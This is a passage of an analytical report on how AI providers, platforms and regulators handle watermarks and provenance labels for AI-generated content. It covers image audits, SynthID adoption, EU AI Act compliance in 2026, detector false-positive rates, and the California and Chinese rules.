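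### What the images contained

A more direct method is to generate pictures and look for the marks, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) did with 50 popular image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They asked each generator for at least two pictures, one of "A PhD student" and one that was clearly a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and the two kinds of hidden watermark that had public detectors. Because outsiders can't check for some marks, a system also passed if its provider stated in the documentation that it marked images.

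On this test 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%, had a machine-readable mark. Five of those marked only some of their images.

| Type of system | Number tested | Any mark | Mark on only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| App or website that names another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| App or website that doesn't name its model | 15 | 3 | 1 |

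Many of the smaller services used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies offer an open-source watermark, but the services' images often lacked it. Six of the 19 systems relied on metadata alone, which is easy to remove.

White House signatories ran five of the systems: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. All five marked their images. Four of the six systems whose providers ran their own models but had not signed, including Midjourney and xAI, did too. With so few systems, the difference is too small to attribute to the pledge. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies have their own reasons to mark images, such as keeping AI pictures out of their training data and off their social networks.

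Visible labels were much rarer. Nine systems put one on the image, and five of those gave users a way to avoid it. Three of the five labelled pictures only in the free version, so customers could pay to avoid the label. In 2025, OpenAI similarly let subscribers on its "pro" plan download some clips from its video app Sora without the visible watermark. That companies can charge for unlabelled output is better evidence than a survey that some customers dislike visible labels, although those customers may object to a logo across the picture rather than to people knowing that AI made it.

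### What platforms do with marked files

Most viewers see a marked file through a social network, which may delete or ignore the mark. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test in which reporters uploaded a single Sora clip with valid Content Credentials to eight platforms. They checked whether each platform kept the credentials and whether it told viewers that the video was synthetic. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open and that didn't mention AI.

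One clip is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate, and not every platform that failed had promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use the credentials to label it, but Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard.

The news outlet Indicator ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%) as AI-generated. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

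Indicator repeated the test some months later with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only one of the five not to improve. Some failures began with the generator, because Meta didn't seem to be attaching Content Credentials to images and videos made on its meta.ai site.

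Both tests measured what an ordinary viewer could see. A platform that reads a mark and uses it internally but shows viewers nothing would fail either test. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that some platforms do this.

YouTube has since become less dependent on other companies' marks. In May 2026 it began to detect AI video itself and label it when the creator hadn't (The Washington Times, 2026). Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's metadata shows that AI generated the whole video. Provenance marks therefore still matter on YouTube, because they can make a label permanent.

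### Why each side waits for the other

A provider gets little credit for a mark that no platform displays, and a platform gains little from being able to read marks if most AI images have none, so each has a reason to wait for the other to act first.

Suppose a platform spends 4 to read and display marks and gains 10 if every AI picture is marked, or proportionately less if fewer are. It then benefits from joining only if more than 40% of AI pictures are marked. Suppose also that a provider spends 2 on marking and gains 5 if every platform displays the marks, again proportionately less if fewer do, so it needs more than 40% of platforms to take part. If 20% of pictures are marked and 20% of platforms display marks, a platform would spend 4 to gain 2 and a provider would spend 2 to gain 1, so nobody joins. If both shares are 60%, platforms and providers gain by joining, and the shares rise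 until everyone has joined.

In the earlier model of two text providers, each often had an incentive to stop marking even if its rival continued. Here, no company gains by leaving once everyone has joined, so the difficulty is getting past 40%. A few large companies could do that by joining at the same time. Google (2026) said when announcing new partners for its SynthID watermark that the approach "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark".

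But coordination can't be the whole explanation. Google owns both Gemini and YouTube, and Meta owns both an image generator and Instagram, so each could have made its own tools and platform work together without outside help. In Indicator's first audit, both companies regularly failed to label content from their own tools. Brendan Quinn, who runs a standards body for the news industry, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

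Platforms also have a commercial reason not to display labels. Carney, Riveros and Tully found that AI disclosures reduced engagement on TikTok, and platforms earn advertising revenue from engagement. If the platform in the example lost 7 in advertising revenue by displaying labels, its total cost would be 11, and it would not display them even if every AI picture carried a mark.

### How the industry converged on two systems

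OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024 and joined the group's steering committee the same year. For some time, its images had no hidden watermark to back up the metadata. Google had a hidden watermark, SynthID, but for a long time only the company and a few testers could check for it. In November 2025, Google began letting anyone upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether it came from Google's AI (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*).

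On 19 May 2026 OpenAI adopted SynthID, the watermark developed by its rival Google. Images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers now carry both SynthID and C2PA metadata, so the watermark can still identify an image after a screenshot removes the metadata. OpenAI opened a public checking page the same day. On 31 July it added SynthID to audio and gave other companies a way to build the check into their own software.

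The South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs also adopted SynthID in May 2026, following Nvidia in 2025. Apple, which had scored zero for marking in Wang and colleagues' assessment, announced in June that a new version of its image generator would put SynthID on every picture, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026). Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, reported that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May.

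A shared watermark is more useful to readers than several private ones. Someone with a suspicious picture usually doesn't know which company's model made it, so with private marks they would have to try each company's detector. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that covers images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

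Providers' marking systems have not yet fully converged. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reviewed the detectors available in summer 2026 (EBU, 2026). Meta used its own watermark, Content Seal, TikTok's detector covered only content from its parent company's tools, and OpenAI's checking page didn't accept video. Google's detector also missed an AI image when someone photographed it on a screen, and Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

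### Voluntary action or preparation for the law?

These steps came just before the EU's legal duty to mark AI output took effect on 2 August 2026. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images eleven weeks before that date and for audio two days before. *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) presented the company's image marks and checking page as part of its support for the EU's new code of practice on marking. Google signed the code in July, but *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) warned that overlapping labels could confuse people.

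Timing alone doesn't prove that the law was the cause. The companies may also have been thinking of the American elections in November 2026, which Meta gave as a reason for its work on AI transparency. Some marking also came before the duty applied. Meta, OpenAI and Google announced plans for C2PA labels in February 2024, about two and a half years earlier, although the EU's AI Act was close to adoption by then. The White House had also described its pledges as a first step towards binding rules, so the companies that signed could expect a law from the start.

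OpenAI announced SynthID for images and audio without any regional limit. When it extended the watermark to text in October 2026, it did so in the EU and said it was doing this to comply with the AI Act, so the law looks like the main reason for marking text. OpenAI could evidently have limited the image marks to Europe as well. The law may therefore explain why the company marked images and audio when it did, but it doesn't fully explain why it marks them everywhere.

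On 14 August 2026, twelve days after the EU duty began, Google let Gemini users switch off the visible watermark on images, videos and songs, except in countries whose laws require one. According to Android Authority (2026), removing the watermark had been among users' ten most popular requests. TechRadar (2026) noted that the change put Gemini "on a par with ChatGPT", which doesn't put visible watermarks on its images. Where no law required the visible mark, Google stopped requiring it of customers who disliked it, as a competitor already did without it, but kept SynthID and the C2PA metadata, which users can't see, on every file.

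### Why images came before text

OpenAI said it started with images and audio because it saw higher risks there. A fake recording of a candidate can do harm within hours, and politicians wrote the pledges of 2023 and 2024 with such fakes in mind. But commercial and technical differences probably also mattered.

People who generate images are less likely than people who generate text to need the result to pass as their own work. Someone who generates an illustration for a slide or a birthday card rarely claims to have drawn it, whereas a student or copywriter who hands in generated text usually presents it as their own. Gemini's users asked Google to remove a visible logo, and a hidden watermark gives them the clean picture they wanted. Hiding the mark doesn't help a student whose teacher has a detector. If most image users don't need to pass the work off as their own, few would leave a provider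 over a hidden mark, and a modest gain in reputation could be enough to make marking worthwhile for the provider.

Some image users, however, have as much to hide as the copywriter, such as an illustrator who sells AI pictures as hand-drawn or someone who sends an insurer a fake photo of a damaged car. They can use the many small image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues found do not mark their output.

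Images also have far more room for a watermark than text does. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains over three million numbers, many of which can be changed slightly without anyone noticing, while a 200-token passage offers at most 200 choices. An image file can also carry signed metadata. A provider that marks images can therefore offer a more reliable check and expect fewer disputes about false accusations.

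Audio seems to fall between images and text. Most people who generate a voice-over don't claim to have spoken it, but audio watermarks can be fragile. In the small test described earlier, Meta's AudioSeal did about as badly as Google's text watermark once someone had edited the output. OpenAI added SynthID to images first, then to audio and last to text. Both the commercial and the technical explanation predict this order, so it isn't evidence of which mattered more.

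## The EU requirement and how providers responded in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Google was the only leading Western provider known to watermark its chatbot's text. By 2 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral had started too, and all four linked the change to the EU's AI Act. But they marked different products in different places, which makes it possible to compare what the law required with what it left to them.

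### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to put a machine-readable mark on the output and make it detectable as AI-generated or AI-altered. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible, allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

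The duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially change the meaning of the user's material. A spelling checker therefore doesn't have to mark its output, but a chatbot that writes a letter from scratch does. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a system rewrites a user's clumsy paragraph. Some police uses are also exempt.

Two further exceptions reflect the technical limits of watermarking. Information Age reports that the rules excuse very short text, and *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code. These exceptions are narrower than the American one for GMO ingredients that tests can't detect, because they cover only specific kinds of content. A provider whose watermark fails on an ordinary 800-word article can't rely on them.

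A large company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe up to €60,000.

In the model of two competing providers, a fine of 3% of revenue changed little if many users were sensitive to marking, but exclusion from the market would change a lot. Some national regulators can threaten both. Poland was the first EU country to finish setting up an AI enforcement office, which opened on 28 October, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The office can inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system.

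The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Loupia (2026) explains in *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* that systems already on the market, including OpenAI's, had until 2 December. The EU's common technical standards for marking and detection were still unfinished at that second deadline. A regulator could easily act against a provider with no watermark, but had no agreed test for whether a weak one was "robust".

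### The code of practice

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply with Article 50(2). Signing the code is voluntary, but the article is binding, so a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that its marks meet the legal standard. The law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for judging compliance, so it may influence companies that never signed it.

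Providers that sign the code of practice agree to mark content in more than one layer. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes this approach, which starts with digitally signed metadata. Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI each combine such metadata with an invisible watermark. Signatories also promise to provide detectors. In return, the European Commission offers them legal certainty and less paperwork.

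About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and 266 had by 18 November. Those totals are a poor guide to how much AI text carries a mark. Only 103 of the 266 had signed the section for providers, and they included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. The other section is for deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems in their work, which have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and some published AI text.

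Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. Yet xAI began to watermark text in November and gave the AI Act as its reason. This suggests that the binding duty can lead a provider to watermark even if it has made no voluntary promise.

### What providers had done by the December deadline

Anthropic moved first, announcing in August that every Claude model launched from 2 August would watermark all its text and that users could not turn the watermark off. This applied worldwide, both in Anthropic's own apps and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic then extended the watermark to older models and now lists support as far back as Claude Opus 3, although the watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models under unusual settings.

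OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. It applies by default only in the European Union, to eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, on all subscription plans. Rijo notes that the company didn't explain what makes text eligible. In August, Information Age had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to apply their marks worldwide.

Elsewhere the main differences concern the API, the interface through which other companies build a model into their own products.

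| Provider | Start of text marking | Default for API customers | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models launched from 2 August | On | No |
| OpenAI | October | Off | Yes |
| xAI | 7 November | On | Yes |
| Mistral | 2 December | Off | Yes |

xAI's Grok models now come under the SpaceX name. SpaceXSI's API documentation, *Output Watermarking*, explains how a customer's administrators can opt out of watermarking. According to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), they can opt out separately for each model, and the default is the same in every region.

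Mistral, a French company, released its marks on the day of the deadline. Mistral says in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* that marking is always on in its assistant, Vibe, including for other companies' models it hosts there. Source code, speech transcripts and text scanned from paper carry no marks.

Google's Gemini already had its text watermark. Meta signed the code, but InfoQ's August account of its marking covers only images, audio and video.

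In early November, ChatGPT's text still had no hidden watermark by default anywhere outside the EU, and Mistral hadn't started watermarking text. Downloaded models carry a watermark only if the person running them sets one up. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IT之家, therefore overstated adoption when he said at the time that North American ChatGPT was the only model still without a hidden text watermark.

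OpenAI did not release its first text watermark, and later introduced a different one by default only in the EU, where the law required it. Before-and-after comparisons often mislead, because companies may already be about to change when a law arrives, but that explanation is unlikely for OpenAI at least. If cheaper technology or a new view of watermarking had prompted the change, OpenAI would have introduced the watermark by default outside the EU too.

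### The API gap

A company that builds an essay-writing service on someone else's model may itself be the provider of an AI system under Article 50(2), in which case it has the legal duty to mark the text. Anthropic marks the text anyway and tells such customers to work out their own obligations. OpenAI and Mistral let these customers decide whether to mark it, in Mistral's case because some may want to add their own marking system. That is sensible for a large publisher that wants every article to carry the same kind of mark.

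It is less reassuring for the essay-writing service, whose customers may be paying for text that nobody can trace. Such a small company faces a low maximum fine, and regulators would have to find it among thousands of others. OpenAI, a single company with a famous product, is much easier to inspect. A default of "off" therefore moves the duty from the providers easiest to inspect to the ones regulators are most likely to miss.

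The default for xAI's customers is better for readers, since many administrators will never change it. Advertisers fought Microsoft's decision to turn on Do Not Track by default because many users would likewise have left it on. But an administrator whose business depends on unmarked text will look for the setting that turns marking off.

### Why some marks crossed the EU's border

Companies sometimes follow a European rule everywhere because that is easier than running two versions of a product. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. She gives five conditions for it:

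- The EU market is too valuable to leave.
- The EU has regulators able to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than those elsewhere.
- The people or activities it covers can't easily move out of its reach.
- Companies can't cheaply separate their European business from the rest.

AI marking meets the first condition, since none of these companies left Europe to avoid it. It only partly meets the second while enforcement offices and technical standards remain incomplete. The fourth holds for ordinary consumers, who won't move abroad to avoid watermarks, but a user who wants unmarked text can switch to a model on their own computer.

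The fifth condition best explains the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said it was marking text globally "because we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". OpenAI found a way within about two months, at least for ChatGPT and Codex, where it deals with users directly. This is harder on an API, because a German customer may be using an American company's software, and the model's provider may see only the American company's account. Both providers avoid having to work out where API users are, Anthropic by marking all API text and OpenAI by marking it only when the customer asks.

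How much a company spends to limit watermarking to certain regions is therefore partly a business decision. It will spend more if it expects to lose many users by watermarking. OpenAI depends heavily on a consumer chatbot that students use, while Anthropic sells a great deal to programmers and businesses, whose code can barely carry a watermark. This difference could explain the two companies' choices, but two companies are too few to establish that it does. Their attitudes to regulation may also differ, and OpenAI said it launched regionally to leave "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

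Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, so it could still change its policy. If it finds a reliable way to limit the watermark to Europe and doesn't use it, that would be good evidence that global marking has little downside for the company. So far it has extended the watermark to more models and has not limited it to fewer countries.

A regional limit also works poorly for text that crosses borders. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU when their systems' output is used inside it, so it may apply when someone in Chicago uses ChatGPT to generate a report for a reader in Paris, even though the user is outside the EU.

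Suppose half of the English-language articles an editor in Paris receives are AI-written, and a fifth of those AI-written articles come from users in the EU. If all of that fifth carries a detectable mark and nothing else does, an unmarked article still has a 44% chance of being AI-written, compared with 50% if nobody marked anything. If marking worldwide reached 90% of AI text, the chance would fall to about 9%.

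### Did Claude's users leave?

Anthropic's announcement led to what Nemecek and colleagues call the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarks. Thousands of people discussed it online. Dozens announced they were cancelling their subscriptions, and the business press interviewed four who had left. Anthropic said cancellations had not risen.

Both accounts can be true. A service with two million subscribers and a 5% monthly cancellation rate loses 100,000 subscribers in an ordinary month. Sixty protest cancellations would be far too few to notice, and even 5,000 would raise the rate only to 5.25%. But if 30% of subscribers disliked the watermark, as OpenAI's survey might suggest, and a tenth of them left in the first month, the extra 60,000 cancellations would raise the rate to 8%, which the company would almost certainly notice. If Anthropic's statement is accurate,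 a mass departure is unlikely, but a small one remains quite possible.

The four interviews show why some people objected, but not how many did. People who announce a cancellation in public are probably unusual, because someone who uses Claude to deceive a teacher or client would prefer to leave quietly. Some who announced a cancellation may not have gone through with it, or may have returned.

Anthropic's figure also has weaknesses. The cancellation rate can stay steady while the kinds of customers leaving change, and it doesn't count people who kept a subscription but took their essays elsewhere, or those who decided not to subscribe. The company hasn't published the underlying numbers.

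The timing also makes August a poor test of long-term losses. The watermark at first applied only to newly launched models, so many subscribers could keep using an unmarked Claude. They also had little reason to move to ChatGPT while they expected OpenAI to mark its text worldwide too. Anthropic had told users that its watermark would not be unusual, because other major developers had signed the same code. On 5 October, Americans learned that ChatGPT would remain unmarked for them by default. From then on, they faced almost exactly the choice in OpenAI's 2023 survey, with the companies' positions reversed. Data from October onwards would therefore be much more informative.

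OpenAI has unintentionally made a better test possible. It could compare the change in ChatGPT use before and after the watermark in EU countries with the change over the same period in Britain and Switzerland. If use rose by 2% in the EU and 5% in the other two countries, the gap would suggest that the watermark reduced use by about 3%. The comparison would be reliable only if holidays, school terms and prices followed similar patterns in both groups and users knew about the watermark. Even then, it would measure only the losses that occur while people can still find unmarked text elsewhere.

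People were clearly interested in avoiding the watermark. A tool advertised as removing it received more than ten thousand bookmarks on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

### The case against Claude's watermark

Many critics, including the technology writer John Gruber, objected that a watermark makes the writing worse. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* sets out the argument. A good writer chooses the word that best fits the meaning and tone. A watermark adds a second criterion, so the model will sometimes choose a less precise word to fit the watermark. A customer who pays for good prose bears this loss in every paragraph, while other people get the benefit.

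Anthropic replies that the model was already choosing at random among acceptable words. It compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly played with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is no worse, but someone who knows pi can later work out where the moves came from. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts rejected the claim that watermarking degrades AI writing.

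The reply is convincing for a single piece of ordinary prose, though the experiment by Ye and colleagues on answers drawn from a source document gives some reason for caution. It is less convincing for repeated use because, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, a fixed key makes several answers to the same request more alike. A novelist who asks for ten versions of an opening line may notice the similarity before any loss of precision. Providers can reduce this effect by varying the random starting point.

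Some of Gruber's readers may also object in principle to a company changing their tool for someone else's benefit. Evidence about quality doesn't address that objection. A defender of the law would have to argue that the public's interest in knowing where a text came from justifies the change, just as road safety justifies speed limiters that lorry drivers didn't ask for.

CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes a more practical fear among fiction writers, that a detected watermark will make work they have shaped and edited look wholly machine-made. CREATe blames social norms for what people assume from a watermark, and not Anthropic, because the company has been open about the mark's limits. That seems fair to Anthropic but doesn't help a novelist whose publisher has already drawn the wrong conclusion. Requiring publishers to ask how the writer used AI before they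 act on a detected watermark would help more.

Critics also said both that the watermark was easy to remove and that nobody could escape it. Nemecek and colleagues treat these claims as contradictory, which they are if they describe the technology. But both can describe people's experience, because someone determined to hide their use of AI can rewrite the text, while an honest writer who has never heard of watermarks will leave the mark in place. If so, the burden falls more heavily on the honest writer.

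Outsiders can settle few of these disputes. They can directly test only one claim about Claude, that its text contains no hidden characters, and inspections so far support Anthropic on that. To test quality, researchers would need matching outputs from the same model with the watermark on and off, which no provider has released. Nemecek and colleagues argue that users who can't check a company's assurances will reasonably imagine the worst. Anthropic could easily reply to Gruber by releasing a few thousand matched answers.

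### How much OpenAI's detector catches

OpenAI published more figures than most providers. Its detector identified about 80% of watermarked psychology passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, with a false positive target of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

That last figure matters most for the purpose of the law, because many people edit a draft before sending it without meaning to evade a detector. If the detector caught 95% of unedited 400-token passages and 17% of edited ones, it would catch 56% of a set split evenly between the two.

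Because the law's standard for marks is the state of the art, it may discourage providers from disclosing how well their marks work. A provider that publishes an excellent detection rate raises the standard by which regulators could judge it and its rivals, while one that publishes nothing leaves regulators with less evidence. Until the EU agrees on a test, companies that report weak results may attract more criticism than those that keep theirs private.

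textGrain's design explains part of the difficulty. In Aaronson's earlier scheme, the key and the preceding words fully determine each word choice, which gives a strong signal but makes the model repeat itself. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes how textGrain keeps the model's word probabilities unchanged while leaving part of each choice to fresh randomness. An "entropy budget" sets the amount of randomness, and raising it makes the writing more varied but the watermark fainter.

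The detector scores each token and adds up the scores. In unmarked text they should average 1, so a 200-token passage should total about 200. To keep false positives at 1%, the detector must flag such a passage only if its total reaches about 234. The paper finds that textGrain's extra randomness makes this total harder to reach. OpenAI says that in its own comparisons textGrain matched or beat the alternatives, including SynthID, but its announcement gave no figures for them.

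### When a 1% error rate isn't 1%

An advertised false positive rate can be wrong even if the mathematics behind it is right. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, explain that many schemes guarantee the rate only on average over all the secret keys a provider might have drawn. If 90% of possible keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%. But a provider normally draws one key and uses it for everyone, and if it draws one of the bad keys, its actual false positive rate is 10%.

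Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks. Their version of textGrain had an average error rate close to 1%, but some keys went well above that. SynthID's detector has a different weakness. It sets its threshold using a sample of human writing, so the threshold may be wrong for text that doesn't resemble the sample. On Python code, no key kept to the advertised rate.

These detectors were reconstructions. OpenAI's isn't public, so the researchers rebuilt it from the company's technical report, and Google and Anthropic may use settings that avoid the problem. A company could also check its own key on many kinds of human text before releasing its detector. For code, an even simpler solution is to have the detector return no result, since the law doesn't require code to be marked.

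For textGrain and similar schemes, Dao and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence before flagging a text. One version of their rule keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 1% by flagging a text only if its score would arise by chance once in 40,000 times, instead of once in 100. This lowers the detection rate only slightly for most watermarks. The correction doesn't work for the type of detector deployed with SynthID, and the researchers advise against using such detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm.

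### Who can read the marks

Each company decides who may run its text detector. Anthropic accepts applications from regulators, news media, researchers, schools, police, fact-checkers and European civil society groups. It also admits some businesses that need to check marks on their own Claude output. OpenAI considers approved researchers and expert organisations case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, not who wrote the prompt. Mistral has put a checking page on the public web.

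OpenAI attributes its caution to missed watermarks and false positives. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* adds that views about the responsible uses of text detection are still developing. The findings of Dao and colleagues support that caution, but it also kept them from testing the real detector. Giving approved researchers access could solve this if OpenAI lets them publish unfavourable results.

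Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable, but the passage that Jarovsky quotes doesn't say by whom. If the purpose is to help experts trace disinformation campaigns, a detector for journalists and researchers largely serves it. But a text watermark does very little to help ordinary people know what they are reading if they can't check it. For example, a tenant who suspects that a chatbot wrote a letter from their landlord's lawyer has a detector available only if the lawyer used Mistral.

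As with Gemini's watermark, students have little reason to avoid a mark that their school can't read. Limiting who can read the mark therefore helps a provider keep customers while complying with the law, whether or not the provider intended this. Schools can apply to Anthropic for access, so a student who knows this might prefer ChatGPT even inside the EU, where both companies mark their text.

A reader with access to every detector would still have to submit a suspicious article separately to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. If all five offered detectors with independent false positive rates of 1%, about 5% of human-written articles would receive at least one false flag. A shared service could correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each provider. Google's public image detector already recognises several companies' marks, but no equivalent exists for text, although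 the law calls for interoperable marks.

Because a public detector also helps people evade the watermark, schools, publishers and libraries could, as a compromise, run checks for their members and limit how often anyone can submit a text. Mistral's page will provide some evidence on whether these restrictions are needed. If Mistral's watermark becomes easy to evade soon after release and Anthropic's doesn't, the case for restricting access will be stronger, though differences between the two watermarks could also explain the result.

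### Unmarked models

The law applies to a company that offers an AI service in the EU, wherever the company is based. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot sell to Europeans, they can't avoid the duty by not signing the code of practice. But all three also release open-weight models, which people can run themselves or rent from a hosting company in another country. Whoever runs the model controls the software that would add a watermark.

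The problem also exists outside China. Mistral released its watermarking software openly and designed it to run fast, so that cost would be a weak reason to leave it out. But customers who host Mistral's models themselves must set their own secret values and keep their own keys. A bank with a legal department will probably do this, but someone who runs a model at home to write essays has no reason to, and a regulator is unlikely to notice.

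Unmarked text can reach European readers by easier routes. An essay service can leave OpenAI's API watermark off, and a ChatGPT user outside the EU gets unmarked text. These routes require no technical skill, so they probably matter more at present than downloaded models. Regulators could limit these routes by inspecting popular services built on APIs and by asking providers to mark API text unless the customer shows that it adds its own mark, but neither step would affect downloaded models.

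No public figures show how many people have moved to unmarked models because of the EU's rule. Downloads of open-weight models would be a poor measure, because people also choose these models for their price and privacy. Researchers could ask European students and freelance writers which models they used in July and December 2026 and, if they switched, why. They could then compare the answers with those of similar people in countries where ChatGPT remained unmarked.

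## California and China: mandates with different reach

California requires hidden marks on AI-generated images, video and audio, but not on text. China's rules also cover text, and they impose duties on platforms, app stores and users as well as providers.

| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Not covered | Covered |
| Visible label | Not required | Required, but users can ask for output without one |
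| Hidden mark | Required, and hard to remove where feasible | Metadata required, watermark encouraged |
| Free public checking tool | Required | Not required |
| Platforms | Must show existing marks from January 2027 | Must show existing marks and flag suspected AI content |
| People who post AI content | No duty | Must declare it |

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed the Act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942 and has amended it twice. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duty began. Senate Bill 1000 then rewrote much of the Act on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect.

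The Act first applied only to providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. An early draft of the Act covered text, and a 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a detection tool that would have included it. According to LexBlog, lawmakers later removed "text" from the duties but left it in the definition of a generative AI system. A company that offers only a text chatbot therefore fits the definition but has no output that it must mark.

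The current wording, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a hidden mark that gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. Where technically feasible, the mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Metadata alone probably doesn't meet that standard, because a screenshot removes it. Providers must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check a file or link for their marks, though they can restrict access to prevent misuse. Senate Bill 1000 dropped an earlier duty to offer users a visible label.

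California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a provider that marked nothing for a year would owe about $1.8 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is less than 0.02% of revenue, while the EU can fine such a company up to 3%.

From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for marks in standard formats, show users what they find and not knowingly remove the marks. All eight platforms that *The Washington Post* tested in 2025 removed the credentials from its test video. Sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host one that doesn't add the required marks. From 2028, new cameras and phones must embed origin data by default.

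The largest providers were already marking images before August, so the Act probably changes little for them. It matters more for small image generators, most of which did not mark their images when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them. A California Legislature analysis of Senate Bill 1000 recorded no timely opposition at an early committee stage. That is consistent with providers losing few customers by marking images, although the bill was partly a clean-up measure that companies had reason to welcome.

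### China's labelling measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They let a text service put its visible label in the text or on the screen around it. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a content number.

Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's technology bureau, explained the design in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, modelled on the "TM" of a trademark. Audio can carry a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Many smaller websites and platforms lack the technical skill to handle watermarks, so the rules don't require them.

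A provider may give a user output without a visible label if the user asks for it and first accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must keep records of the transaction for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. App stores must check an AI app's labelling before listing the app.

Platforms have to sort what people upload:

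- If the metadata shows that AI made a file, the platform tells viewers so.
- If the metadata shows nothing but the user declares AI content, the platform says that AI may have made it.
- If the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI that the user didn't declare, it flags the content as suspected AI.

Yu says platforms have no duty to search for such traces. Read literally, that means a platform that doesn't look for them never has to flag anything as suspected. But regulators asked for more in February 2026, when they ordered platforms to step up inspections, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

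### Compliance and enforcement in China

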